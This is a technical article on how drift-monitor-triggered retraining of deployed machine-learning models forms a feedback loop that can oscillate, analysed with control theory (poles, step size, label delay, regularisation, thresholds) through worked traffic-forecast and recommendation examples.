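# Oscillation and instability when drift monitors trigger retraining of deployed models

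## How monitored retraining forms a feedback loop

Organisations retrain machine-learning models because conditions change after training. Some use a monitor to time the retraining. The monitor is software that compares recent data, or the model's recent accuracy, with a baseline and starts training a replacement once the difference passes a limit. This forms a feedback loop, because each new model changes the quantity that triggers retraining. Where people act on the predictions, the new model can also change the events it predicts. The loop may then oscillate, with each correction causing the error that triggers the next. Control engineers have studied this behaviour for decades, and since the early 2000s software engineers have applied their theory to programs that adjust themselves while running.

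### Models, drift and monitors

Training sets a model's adjustable parameters so that its outputs fit past data. Once deployed, the model takes in live data, and people or other programs act on its outputs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation service whose model forecasts the driving time from a concert hall to the motorway on two routes, a main road and a smaller back road. When the concert ends, so many people can take the road with the shorter forecast that it fills up and may no longer be the faster one.

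Drift is a change over time in a deployed model's input data, or in the relation between its inputs and the outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) distinguish these two forms in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change, as when more people start driving late at night but the relation between the hour and the driving time stays the same. In a concept shift, that relation changes. For example, if roadworks add ten minutes to every evening drive, a model fitted to last month's trips is now wrong.

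A model with outdated parameters doesn't crash. It still returns plausible numbers on time, so teams have to monitor more than server load and error messages. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A team defines the expected behaviour, a baseline for comparison and an acceptable range, then checks evidence from the running system against them. A drift monitor does this for the data or for the model's accuracy. The most direct quantity to monitor is the mismatch, which is the gap between the deployed model's predictions and the data gathered under its deployment. For the navigation service, the mismatch is the difference between predicted and actual driving times.

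The trigger is the rule that determines whether a monitor's reading starts retraining. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning pipelines, lists five occasions for retraining: a person's request, a schedule, the arrival of new data, a drop in accuracy, and a marked change in the distribution of the inputs. Only the last two make the timing depend on a drift monitor. Operators monitor the inputs when accuracy is hard to measure, often because the true outcomes come late or never. Retraining then follows a fixed sequence: extract and prepare recent data, fit new parameters, check the result against the current model, and release it.

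The feedback loop runs without human involvement less often than the diagrams suggest. Google Cloud describes the fully manual process as the most common one, with a new version going live perhaps a couple of times a year. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that detection is largely automatic, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. There is also little evidence about live behaviour. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, nine evaluate it in live production and 45 offer no formal evaluation.

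### The MAPE-K loop

A standard design for software that monitors and adjusts itself came from IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, the company's senior vice president of research, gave a keynote at Harvard on what he called autonomic computing, after the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. IBM followed with a manifesto in October, out of concern that computing systems were growing too complex for people to install, tune and repair by hand.

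*The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed an architecture for this idea. It pairs a managed element, such as a database or a server, with an autonomic manager that monitors it, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it. These four activities draw on shared knowledge, and the initials give the name MAPE-K. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version of the design, in which the managed system deals with what users want and the managing system deals with how well the managed system does it.

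Monitored retraining fits this description closely. The forecasting service is the managed system. Monitoring means logging forecasts and trips, and analysis means testing whether the mismatch has passed its limit. Planning includes choosing the training data, fitting the model and validating it. Execution is the release. The knowledge includes the baseline, the thresholds and the record of earlier model versions. The pipeline still fits the scheme if an engineer has to approve each release, though the approval slows it down.

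Kephart and Chess also warned that when several adaptive parts adjust to one another, an optimiser may have to deal with "a collective mode of oscillation rather than a drifting environmental signal". They had interacting software agents in mind, but drivers who respond to forecasts and a model that then learns from those drivers adjust to each other in a similar way.

### The pipeline as a control loop

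Diao, Hellerstein and colleagues (2005), in *A Control Theory Foundation for Self-Managing Computing Systems*, pointed out that IBM's architecture is in essence a blueprint for feedback control, and matched its parts to those of a control loop. Their example is a cluster of web servers that should run at no more than 66 percent of processor capacity, so that two machines can take over if a third fails. A controller compares measured use with that figure and raises or lowers the number of connections each server accepts. The same exercise for retraining gives this:

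| Part of a control loop | In monitored retraining | In the navigation service |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled system | The deployed model and the people who act on its output | The forecasts, the two roads and the drivers |
| Control input | The model's parameters | The forecast for each road |
| Sensor | Logging, collection of outcomes, the monitor's statistic | Average gap between forecast and driven minutes over a week |
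| Reference value | The mismatch the operator will accept | For instance, three minutes |
| Controller | The trigger and the training procedure | The three-minute rule and the fit to recent trips |
| Actuator | The release step | New forecasts on drivers' phones |
| Disturbance | Change from outside | Roadworks, a new housing estate |
| Noise | Errors and accidents of measurement | A driver who stops for petrol |
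| Delay | Waiting for outcomes, then collecting, training, checking and releasing | The time from a trip to the first forecast that takes account of it |

Some of these entries involve a choice about what to include in the controlled system. The drivers belong in it, although most pipeline diagrams leave them out, because a new forecast changes the driving times later used to evaluate it. If the system includes only the model, retraining looks like maintenance that updates the parameters and lowers the error.

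The controller also differs from the one in the web-server example, where the size of the adjustment depends on the size of the error. A retraining trigger either fires or doesn't, so a mismatch of four minutes starts the same procedure as one of fourteen. How far the forecast then moves depends on the training procedure, which doesn't account for how drivers will respond.

Retraining is a sensible response to a disturbance, which changes how the control input affects the output. Noise changes only the monitor's reading, so retraining triggered by noise has nothing to correct.

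Label delay, the time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome, is only one part of the delay in the loop. It is under an hour for a drive but may be years for a loan. Even short delays can matter on the road. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) analyzes a simple traffic-flow model and shows how drivers who choose routes by outdated travel times can make traffic unstable. In that model, giving the information to only some drivers prevents the congestion because fewer of them overreact. The mechanism is the same in retraining, although the traffic loop is faster and runs within a single journey.

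Describing monitored retraining as a control loop simplifies it. Weyns, Schmerl and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Better Adaptive Systems by Combining MAPE, Control Theory, and Machine Learning* that classical control works well when the controlled variable responds to the controller in a fairly simple way and that response stays roughly the same. A large model has many parameters, and drivers change their habits. Treating the forecast for one road as the only variable that changes leaves most of this out, so any prediction about retraining drawn from control theory relies on the same simplification.

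### Where the drift comes from

The mismatch can grow for reasons unrelated to the model, such as new roadworks or the start of a school term. Retraining suits this kind of drift, called exogenous drift, because the new fit absorbs the change and the forecast does not affect the roadworks.

Drift is endogenous when deploying the model changes the data. This performative effect can make predictions defeat or fulfil themselves. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, contrasts traffic predictions, which tend to defeat themselves because drivers jam the recommended road, with online recommendations, which tend to fulfil themselves because users click on what the model ranks highly. Fybish and Susnjak find both effects in hospitals. A warning that a patient is likely to be readmitted prompts follow-up care that may prevent the readmission, whereas a forecast of death may lead doctors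 to withdraw treatment that would have kept the patient alive. Performative effects also complicate traffic forecasting itself, and *Stochastic Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2024) treats drivers' choices and the forecasting models as one self-referential system.

Most real drift is probably a mixture. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the distribution of the data at time *t* as a weighted mixture of two others:

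$$Q_t = (1-w_t)\,M_\theta + w_t E_t.$$

Here Q_t is the mixture, M_θ is the data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and E_t is the data the model does not influence. The weight w_t ranges from 0, where the deployed model alone determines the distribution, to 1, where the distribution drifts independently of the model.

A model's predictions can also determine which outcomes enter its training data, even without changing any outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a lender whose later data contain only the loans that its model led it to approve. The navigation service has the same problem if its forecast for the back road is far too high. Nobody drives there, so the service records no trips and retraining never corrects the error. A monitor can detect the mismatch on the main road, but it lacks the data that would reveal the error on the back road. In the extreme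 case, the model generates the data, as when developers train language models on text from earlier models, a loop that Hardt also analyses. A navigation service would create a small version of this loop if it filled gaps in its records with its own forecasts and then trained on the completed records.

Ordinary monitoring treats drift as independent of the model. Google Cloud's guide interprets a marked change in the inputs as a hint that the model "has gone stale" and needs fresh data, which is correct when the cause is external, such as roadworks. If the model caused the change, retraining on fresh data produces a new model that causes another change, and as Kehrenberg and colleagues observe, the operator soon has to retrain again. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that a standard detector cannot distinguish these two cases, and proposes a special detector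 for model-induced drift.

### Stability, accuracy, settling time and overshoot

Diao and colleagues judge a control loop by four properties, which an invented example can illustrate for retraining. Suppose a forecast of 25 minutes for the main road would prove correct, and each minute the forecast falls below 25 attracts enough cars to add 0.8 minutes to the drive. The service retrains every week, without a trigger, and sets the new forecast to the past week's average driving time. It starts with a forecast of 20 minutes. The road fills and the drive takes 29 minutes, so the next forecast is 29. Drivers now avoid the road, the drive takes 21.8 minutes, and the next three forecasts are 21.8, 27.6 and 23.0 minutes.

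The swings are shrinking, so the loop is stable. Had each minute added 1.2 minutes to the drive, the forecasts would have run 20, 31, 17.8, 33.6, each further from 25 than the one before. Real driving times cannot grow for ever, so the swings would eventually stop growing and continue at a constant size. Diao and colleagues write that instability in computing systems usually takes this form, a limit cycle between extreme values. Whether the swings shrink or grow depends on quantities that control engineers call gain and poles.

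"Stable" also has a weaker meaning. In *Towards Bridging the Gap between Control and Self-Adaptive System Properties*, Cámara, Weyns and colleagues (2020) point out that control theory calls a system stable if its error stays within bounds, and *asymptotically* stable only if the error approaches zero. A forecast that alternated between 20 and 30 minutes indefinitely could therefore count as stable in the weaker sense. The stricter sense is more useful for retraining, since an operator gains little from a forecast that is wrong by the same amount every week.

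A feedback loop is accurate if its measured output settles at the reference value or close enough to it. Here the forecasts approach 25 minutes, where the forecast matches the actual drive time and another retraining would change nothing. Such a model is called performatively stable. It is not necessarily the best model for the drivers, who might get home sooner if traffic were divided differently.

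Settling time is how long the loop takes to come within a set margin of its resting value, commonly two percent, and stay there. Starting from 20 minutes, the weekly forecasts need eleven retrainings, about two and a half months, to stay within half a minute of 25. Overshoot is how far the output goes past its resting value before settling. The first retraining moves the forecast from five minutes too low to four minutes too high.

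### What MAPE-K does not ask

A team could build every component of the MAPE-K design for this service to specification and still get the version with growing swings. Shaw (2025), in *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems*, argues more generally that many design methods have expectations their notation does not express, so a design can be well formed and still fail to meet them. Shaw wants these expectations written down as obligations on the designer, much as the author of a proof by induction must supply a base case and an induction step. In Shaw's account, MAPE does not require designers to be explicit about how they achieve control. Someone who builds a system to hold a quantity at a reference value should show that the value is reachable, that the control actions move the system towards it, and that this remains true under outside disturbance.

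Shaw does not expect a full mathematical proof, because classical control theory can give complete guarantees only for simple relations, and those in modern adaptive software are more complex. Control theory's questions still apply, including how well the tracked metric reflects the real state of the process and how a correction affects it. Similarly, Weyns and colleagues credit control theory with formal checks of stability, often before anything runs, but consider MAPE better for restructuring software and trading one goal against another.

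A retraining pipeline is most likely to skip the question of what effect a correction will have. Google Cloud's guide requires a new model to beat the current one on a test set before release, and then to pass a trial on live requests. But the test set comes from trips made under the old 20-minute forecast. Those trips took 29 minutes, so the new 29-minute forecast easily beats the old one. The new forecast also does well in a live trial with one driver in fifty, because so few drivers hardly change the traffic on the main road. Its error appears only after the full release, when every driver has it.

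## Gain, delay and step size in a simple retraining loop

A test on old trips cannot show how wrong the 29-minute forecast will be once every driver has it. A short calculation can, provided the operator knows how strongly drivers respond. Hardt supplies a model simple enough for this, in which the average outcome has one part that the forecast leaves alone and another that moves in proportion to it:

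$$y = s + b\,m.$$

Here *m* is the deployed prediction and *y* is the average outcome that follows. Hardt calls *s* the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model. The response coefficient *b* is the change in the outcome when the prediction rises by one unit. It is negative if predictions are self-defeating and positive if they are self-fulfilling. The main road in the earlier example has *s* = 45 and *b* = −0.8, so a forecast of 20 minutes leads to a drive of 45 − 16 = 29 minutes.

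### The pole of full retraining

Full retraining sets the next prediction to the average outcome just observed. Counting deployments with *k*, this gives

$$m(k+1) = s + b\,m(k).$$

The prediction rests where it equals its own outcome, at *m\** = *s*/(1 − *b*). For the road that is 45/1.8 = 25 minutes. Subtracting *m\** from both sides leaves

$$m(k+1) - m^* = b\,\bigl(m(k) - m^*\bigr),$$

so every retraining multiplies the deviation from the resting point by *b*. Control engineers call such a factor a pole. As Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues explain in *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems*, a loop is unstable if its pole is larger than 1 in size, it settles faster the closer the pole is to 0, and a negative pole makes it oscillate. With a pole of −0.8 the forecast alternates between too low and too high, and each error is four fifths of the one before.

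By the same algebra, if roadworks add ten minutes to *s*, the resting forecast rises by only 10/1.8, or about 5.6 minutes, because some drivers now avoid the road.

Hardt's model allows the mix of inputs to change in any way, as long as every kind of case still occurs. If more people start driving at night, the training data contain more night trips, but the best forecast for a night trip is still the average night trip. A monitor that watches only the inputs could therefore trigger retraining that changes nothing. (This assumes a model flexible enough to fit every input separately and enough data to do it, which real pipelines only approach.)

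A constant *b* is the stronger assumption. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that people often act on a prediction only when it passes a cutoff, as when doctors treat every patient whose estimated risk exceeds it. The outcome then jumps at the cutoff, so no single *b* describes the response. The general conditions for convergence replace *b* with an upper limit on the response, but they also exclude jumps.

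### When drivers overreact

Suppose the service now forecasts the share of evening trips on the main road that will be free of delay, a number from 0 to 1. Let *s* = 1.25 and *b* = −1.5, so raising the forecast by 0.1 attracts enough cars to lower the true share by 0.15. The resting point is 1.25/2.5 = 0.5. The service clips any value outside the range from 0 to 1.

Starting from 0.6, full retraining gives 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625, 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. The swings grow by half each time until they reach the limits of the range, and the loop then stays in a limit cycle between 0 and 1, where every forecast is as wrong as it can be. When the service forecasts a clear road, every trip is delayed, so retraining makes it forecast delays, and the road is then clear.

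Full retraining overshoots because the mismatch between forecast and outcome is larger than the forecast's distance from the resting point. At 0.6, the forecast is 0.1 above the resting point, but the outcome is 0.35, so the mismatch is 0.25. In general, the mismatch is 1 − *b* times the distance to the resting point, here 2.5 times. Full retraining corrects the whole mismatch, which moves the forecast to 0.15 below the resting point.

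The loop would be more stable if fewer drivers responded to the forecast. In the mixture model of Lee and Zrnic, where a share *w* of the data does not depend on the model, the bound on how fast deviations grow or shrink contains the factor 1 − *w*. In the affine model the pole becomes (1 − *w*)*b*, so full retraining on this road becomes stable once more than a third of drivers ignore the forecast.

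### Moving part of the way

An operator can seldom choose how many drivers listen, but can choose how far each update moves. Let the step size η be the fraction of the way from the old model to the freshly fitted one:

$$m(k+1) = (1-\eta)\,m(k) + \eta\,\bigl(s + b\,m(k)\bigr).$$

Hardt proves results for full retraining and for training on one example per deployment. The formulas that follow for partial updates and late labels are a new derivation from the same affine model, and published results on equivalent equations confirm several of them. The resting point is still *s*/(1 − *b*), and subtracting it gives

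$$m(k+1) - m^* = \bigl[1 - \eta(1-b)\bigr]\,\bigl(m(k) - m^*\bigr).$$

The pole is now 1 − η(1 − *b*). The product η(1 − *b*) is the gain of the loop: a deviation of one unit causes a mismatch of 1 − *b*, and the update corrects a fraction η of it. The loop is stable if the gain lies between 0 and 2. When *b* is below 1, this means

$$\eta < \frac{2}{1-b}.$$

For the road with *b* = −1.5, the step size limit is 0.8. A step of 0.5 gives a pole of −0.25 and moves the forecast from 0.6 to 0.475, 0.506 and then 0.498, which is very close to its final value of 0.5. A step of 0.4 would reach 0.5 in one update because the gain is then 1. With steps below 0.4, the forecast approaches 0.5 from one side, and with steps between 0.4 and 0.8, it overshoots by less each time.

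A smaller step can also converge faster. On the milder road, with *b* = −0.8, full retraining needed eleven updates for the forecast to settle within half a minute of 25 minutes. A half step takes the forecast from 20 to 24.5 minutes in one update and to 24.95 in the next.

In control terms, the partial update is an integral controller, which adds a fixed fraction of the current error to the current setting. Abdelzaher and colleagues note that such a controller brings the measured output to its reference value in the steady state. Here the error is the mismatch, so if the loop is stable, the mismatch settles at zero regardless of the step size.

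The same equation appears in economics, in the cobweb model of farm prices. Farmers who plant according to last year's price grow too much after a year of high prices and too little after a year of low ones, and the price can swing more and more widely. In *Adaptive Expectations and Cobweb Phenomena*, Nerlove (1958) replaced last year's price with an expectation that moves only part of the way towards it, which can stabilise the market. Critics of the cobweb model object that farmers would notice their repeated mistakes. This objection is weaker for a retraining pipeline, which is designed to fit the latest data.

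*REFLEX* (Nagarajan and Ashok, 2026) tests a retraining loop in a simulated bond market, where dealers retrain their pricing models on the trades that their own prices attract. A dealer with a narrow gap between buying and selling prices draws more customers who know where the market is heading. The model fitted to those trades widens the gap, these customers leave, and the next fit narrows it again. With complete refitting, each retraining multiplied a deviation by about −1.2.

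Nagarajan and Ashok then stopped each refit after a set number of optimisation steps. Their formula for the resulting pole is the partial-update formula in different notation. They estimated that each step covers about 34 percent of the remaining distance, so five steps give η = 0.87, below the limit of 0.91, and eight give η = 0.96, above it. The measured pole had magnitude 0.70 after five steps, which is stable, and 1.54 after eight, which is unstable. Both results agree with the formula on stability, but the magnitudes match less well, since the formula gives 0.93 and 1.12. After twelve steps the measured pole was −4.5, which the formula cannot produce. The experiment used three random seeds and estimated the one free parameter from the same measurements, so it supports the existence and rough position of a limit more strongly than the exact pole values.

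Shrinking the step to avoid oscillation also makes the model follow outside changes less closely, though tracking them was the reason for retraining. If an outside trend moves the resting point by *v* between retrainings, a stable loop trails it by *v* divided by the gain. With *b* = −1.5, a step of 0.5 trails by 0.8*v* and a step of 0.1 by 4*v*.

### Training on old outcomes

So far each update has used outcomes produced by the current model. With a label delay of *d* deployments, the newest complete outcomes belong to the model deployed *d* updates earlier:

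$$m(k+1) = (1-\eta)\,m(k) + \eta\,\bigl(s + b\,m(k-d)\bigr).$$

The resting point does not move, but deviations now depend on several earlier ones. Writing *z* for the factor per update, a solution that grows or shrinks as *z*ᵏ has to satisfy

$$z^{d+1} - (1-\eta)\,z^{d} - \eta b = 0.$$

This equation has *d* + 1 roots, some of them usually complex, and each is a pole. The loop is stable only if all of them are smaller than 1 in size. For one deployment of delay and *b* below −1, the condition reduces to η < 1/|*b*|. For two, with *c* = −*b*, the largest stable step solves *c*(*c* − 1)η² + *c*η = 1. The limits for three strengths of response are:

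| Response coefficient *b* | No delay | One deployment | Two deployments | Three deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.528 | 0.428 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 0.172 |

The 1s in the first row mean that even full retraining is stable. If *b* is between −1 and 1, no delay can destabilise this loop at any step up to 1, although delay makes it settle more slowly. Delay can destabilise the loop when the response is strong enough that the operator needs small steps even without delay. For *b* = −1.5 and a delay of ten deployments, the largest stable step is only about 0.18.

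Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad study this recursion in *Cobweb Theorems with Production Lags and Price Forecasting*, for copper and other goods whose producers must decide long before they sell. Their exact conditions for the two shortest lags give limits of 0.8 and 0.667 at this response strength. They relied on numerical work for longer lags, but a theorem by Kuruklis, restated in Čermák's *A note on asymptotic stability conditions for a three-term linear difference equation*, gives an exact condition for any whole-number delay. For a delay of two deployments, it gives the limit of 0.528.

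The stability margin is how much stronger or later the reaction could become before the loop turns unstable, and these limits show that it shrinks as delay grows. In the road example with *b* = −1.5, where the half step worked well, drivers could react twice as strongly without delay before the swings began to grow. With one deployment of delay they could react a third more strongly, and with two only 4 percent more. With three, the loop is unstable even if the drivers' reaction stays the same.

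Near the stability limit, oscillations die out too slowly for stability to be of much practical use. With a half step and two deployments of delay, the slowest oscillation shrinks by about 1.2 percent per update and takes about 56 updates to halve. Farina and Perdomo suggest that a large social media platform might deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that rate, the oscillation would take more than a year to halve.

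Other retraining models can also use up the margin. Two navigation services with *b* = −0.8 each, both fitting their forecasts to the same driving times, behave together like one service with *b* = −1.6. Nagarajan and Ashok measured this effect among their simulated dealers. The pole's magnitude was 0.79 with one dealer, 1.37 with two who shared the same informed customers, and 2.48 with three. Each dealer could have checked its own loop alone and found it stable. These figures come from a single random seed, but they are within 13 percent of the one-dealer value multiplied by the number of dealers.

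Because *d* counts deployments, it depends on how often the service retrains. If outcomes arrive two weeks late, a service that retrains weekly has *d* = 2. A service that retrains every three weeks can wait for outcomes from its current model, which reduces *d* to 0 and raises the largest stable step from 0.528 to 0.8. A cooldown, or minimum wait between adaptations, can reduce *d* in the same way.

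An unstable loop diverges slowly when the delay is long enough. Dufresne and Vázquez-Abad prove that as the lag grows, no pole can stay much above 1 in magnitude. In one of their unstable examples, the largest pole had a magnitude of 1.038 at a lag of ten periods and 1.013 at forty. The oscillation grows slowly over a long period, and an operator could easily mistake it for a trend or a seasonal pattern.

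They also show that averaging over past prices has much the same effect as a small step. With the shortest lag and equal weights on the last *n* prices, the market is stable as long as *c* is below *n*. Similarly, when *b* = −1.5, a retrained model fitted to equal amounts of data from the last two deployments would settle, while one fitted only to data from the latest deployment oscillates. Teams often choose the length of the training window to balance having recent data against having more data, and that choice also sets the gain.

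How the update uses late outcomes matters too. The equation above fits the new model to old outcomes. A team might instead take the old model's mismatch and add it to the current prediction, for instance by raising this week's forecast by four minutes because the forecast of two weeks ago was four minutes too low. In that case the whole mismatch is late, and the limits are tighter. Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-X_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*, restates the exact condition, which in the present terms is

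$$0 < \eta(1-b) < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}.$$

The right-hand side is 2 without delay, 1 with one deployment of delay and 0.618 with two. For *b* = −1.5, the largest stable step therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and then to about 0.25. With delay, the loop can oscillate even if nobody reacts to the forecast (*b* = 0). In that case, with full correction and one deployment of delay, a forecast that starts five minutes too high has errors of 5, 5, 0, −5, −5, 0 and 5 minutes, and the cycle repeats indefinitely, because every correction acts twice before its effect shows up in the data.

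### Predictions that fulfil themselves

Self-fulfilling predictions cause a different instability. Hardt's example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. Suppose for simplicity that the platform instead predicts the share of visitors who will play a video, with *s* = 0.1 and *b* = 1.2. Starting from a prediction of 0.2, repeated full retraining gives 0.34, 0.508, 0.71, 0.95 and then 1, the largest possible share. The predictions rise without alternating because the pole is positive.

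A smaller step slows this but cannot stop it. If *b* is above 1, the fitted model is farther from the resting point than the current model is, so any step towards the fitted model leads away from the resting point. The pole 1 + η(*b* − 1) is therefore above 1 for every positive η. With a step of 0.1, the same video takes 39 retrainings instead of 5 to reach the maximum, which gives the operator time to notice.

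This failure is also harder to detect by monitoring prediction error. In the limit cycle on the road, the mismatch is 1 after every deployment, the largest value possible. On the video platform, the mismatch never exceeds 0.3 in this example, and it is zero once the prediction reaches 1, because the model's own ranking has by then created the popularity it predicts.

If *b* lies between 0 and 1, the loop is stable but slow. At *b* = 0.9, full retraining removes only a tenth of the deviation each time, and a half step removes a twentieth. Small steps help when predictions are self-defeating, but they slow a self-fulfilling loop, whether it is converging or diverging.

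### Regularisation as damping

Hardt's remedy works for both signs of *b*. Regularisation is a penalty on the size of a model's parameters or predictions, which developers normally add to stop a model from fitting accidents in its training data. Hardt adds δ times the squared prediction to the squared error. The best fit is then the average outcome divided by 1 + δ, and retraining becomes

$$m(k+1) = \frac{s + b\,m(k)}{1+\delta}.$$

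The pole is *b*/(1 + δ), so a large enough penalty δ stabilizes the loop no matter how strong the response is. In the video platform example, δ = 0.5 reduces the pole from 1.2 to 0.8. In the road example with *b* = −1.5, setting δ = 1 moves the pole to −0.75.

However, δ moves the resting point to *s*/(1 + δ − *b*). With δ = 1, the road forecast settles at 0.36 instead of 0.5. Fewer drivers then choose the main road, and 71 percent of trips are free of delay, twice the forecast share. At the resting point, the outcome differs from the prediction by δ times the prediction, and retraining does not remove this error. A trigger with a limit below this difference would keep firing, and each retraining would return the same model.

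Hardt argues that the order of the predictions often matters more than their level, and a penalty can preserve that order. Suppose a second video has *s* = 0.05, half the stable signal of the first. Without a penalty, the predictions for both videos rise to 1 and the difference between them disappears. With δ = 0.5, they settle at 0.33 and 0.17, in the same order and proportion as the stable signals. For rankings, Hardt also proposes rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each fit instead of using a penalty. When positive feedback is equally strong for every item, this recovers the ranking by stable signal from almost any starting point.

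Without the condition of equal strength, two videos with the same stable signal can end up with different predictions. If both have a stable signal of 0.1 but respond to prominence with *b* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.6, their penalised predictions settle at 0.33 and 0.11. The ranking then reflects how much each video gains from promotion. Hardt allows for such differences and acknowledges that they mean the resting predictions need not line up with the stable signal.

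The penalty can pull towards a fixed reference value *r* instead of zero, which would make little sense for driving times. The pole is then the same and the resting point becomes (*s* + δ*r*)/(1 + δ − *b*), so a good reference keeps the error small. If the penalty pulls towards the currently deployed model, the update is exactly a partial step with η = 1/(1 + δ). This leaves the resting point unchanged but cannot stabilise a loop with *b* above 1, because the reference moves with the runaway prediction. Such a strongly self-fulfilling loop needs an anchor that it does not move. Hardt extends the idea to language models that train on their own text, where human-written data can be the anchor.

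### Estimating the response

All these choices depend on *b*, which the operator does not know in advance. Hardt shows that two successive retrainings reveal it if *s* and *b* stay constant. Each change in the prediction is then the previous change multiplied by the pole, so under full retraining

$$b = \frac{m(k+2)-m(k+1)}{m(k+1)-m(k)}.$$

The first three forecasts for the road were 0.6, 0.35 and 0.725, so the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.375/(−0.25) = −1.5. The operator can then compute *s* = 0.35 + 1.5 × 0.6 = 1.25 and the resting point of 0.5, and deploy that forecast immediately. With regularisation, the ratio must be multiplied by 1 + δ to get *b*. With a partial step, the ratio is the pole 1 − η(1 − *b*), which can be solved for *b*. For a model with many inputs, Hardt compares the two changes across all inputs at once.

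The method does not require the loop to settle, so it also works on an unstable loop until clipping begins. In the limit cycle, the forecasts 1, 0 and 1 give an estimate of −1, which understates the response by a third. If *b* is above 1, the computed resting point is performatively stable, but ordinary retraining would move away from it after the slightest error. For the first video, that point is 0.1/(1 − 1.2) = −0.5, which is not a possible share.

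The estimate fails if the world drifts at the same time, as Hardt acknowledges. Suppose nobody reacts to the forecast, so *b* = 0, but a new bypass makes the main road a little clearer every week. Successive forecasts might be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The ratio of successive changes is then 1, which looks like a self-fulfilling loop about to become unstable. If good and bad weeks alternate, the ratio is −1, which looks like drivers overreacting. The error in the estimate is the outside change divided by the last change in the prediction, so it is largest when the loop has nearly settled. This is a serious weakness because outside change is common, which is why drift monitors exist.

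Deliberately varying the predictions can help show whether they are causing the drift. The detector in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* divides the inputs into blocks, gives each block a fixed prediction regardless of what the model would predict, and swaps the predictions after a set time. If some kinds of case become more or less common in step with the swaps, the predictions are probably the cause, since outside causes such as roadworks and school terms do not follow that schedule. In simulated data streams, the detector found the effect more often when each prediction stayed in place longer, and less often when the ordinary model handled more of the cases. In each experiment without an effect, it raised false alarms in at most 20 percent of runs.

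The detector shows that an effect exists but does not measure *b*. A navigation service could adapt the idea by adding two minutes to its forecast in some weeks, subtracting two in others, and comparing the driving times. To measure the response after a full release, it would have to do this for all its drivers, giving them forecasts it expects to be wrong.

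## What thresholds, hysteresis and cooldowns can and cannot fix

The loops so far retrained on a schedule. A drift monitor triggers retraining only when the mismatch exceeds a threshold, so the model stays unchanged most of the time. The forecast stays the same between updates, but this does not rule out oscillation from one update to the next, because the threshold only determines when an update happens and the size of each update still depends on the gain.

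### Counting retrainings after a shock

The mismatch is (1 − *b*) times the prediction's distance from the resting point, so each update multiplies both by the pole *p* = 1 − η(1 − *b*). The trigger results below, like the formulas for late labels, are new derivations from the affine model.

Suppose an outside shock creates a mismatch of size *M*, and the service retrains whenever the mismatch exceeds a threshold *T*. After *n* retrainings the mismatch has size *M*|*p*|ⁿ. If |*p*| lies between 0 and 1, the service therefore stops at the smallest whole number *n* that satisfies

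$$n \ge \frac{\ln(M/T)}{\ln(1/|p|)}.$$

Suppose roadworks add ten minutes to every drive on the main road, where *b* = −0.8 and the threshold is one minute. Under full retraining, the mismatch is 10, −8, 6.4 and then −5.1 minutes, and the service retrains eleven times before the size of the mismatch falls below one minute. A step of 5/9 makes the pole zero, so a single retraining is enough. The table gives the number of retrainings for other responses, again with a shock ten times the threshold. Its last column uses a stricter rule, under which retraining, once started, continues until the mismatch is down to half the threshold.

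| Response coefficient *b* | Step size η | Pole | Retrainings, stopping at the threshold | Retrainings, stopping at half the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 | 11 | 14 |
| −0.8 | 5/9 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 22 | 29 |
| −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | endless | endless |
| −1.5 | 1/2 | −0.25 | 2 | 3 |

The threshold affects these counts only weakly because they depend on its logarithm. Tripling it to three minutes on the main road still leaves six retrainings. The step size matters much more, and whether to increase or decrease it depends on the sign of *b*. At *b* = 0.8, where even the full retraining step was too small, halving it doubles the number of retrainings.

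When *b* is below −1, full retraining makes each mismatch larger than the last, so once the trigger fires, it fires after every later update, whatever the threshold. On the road where *b* = −1.5 and the service forecasts the share of trips free of delay, suppose the forecast is steady at 0.5 and the threshold is 0.2. Roadworks lower the stable signal from 1.25 to 1, creating a mismatch of 0.25. Full retraining then drives the forecast into the limit cycle between 0 and 1, where the mismatch is always 1, and the cycle continues after the roadworks end. A higher threshold would have prevented retraining after this shock, but to stop the cycle as well, it would have to equal the largest possible mismatch, and the trigger would then never fire.

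If *b* is above 1, the trigger falls silent only once the prediction has run to the end of its range.

### The error inside the dead band

A threshold creates a dead band, a range of mismatch within which the service does nothing. The prediction can stay anywhere in that range, at a distance from the resting point of up to

$$|m-m^*| \le \frac{T}{1-b}.$$

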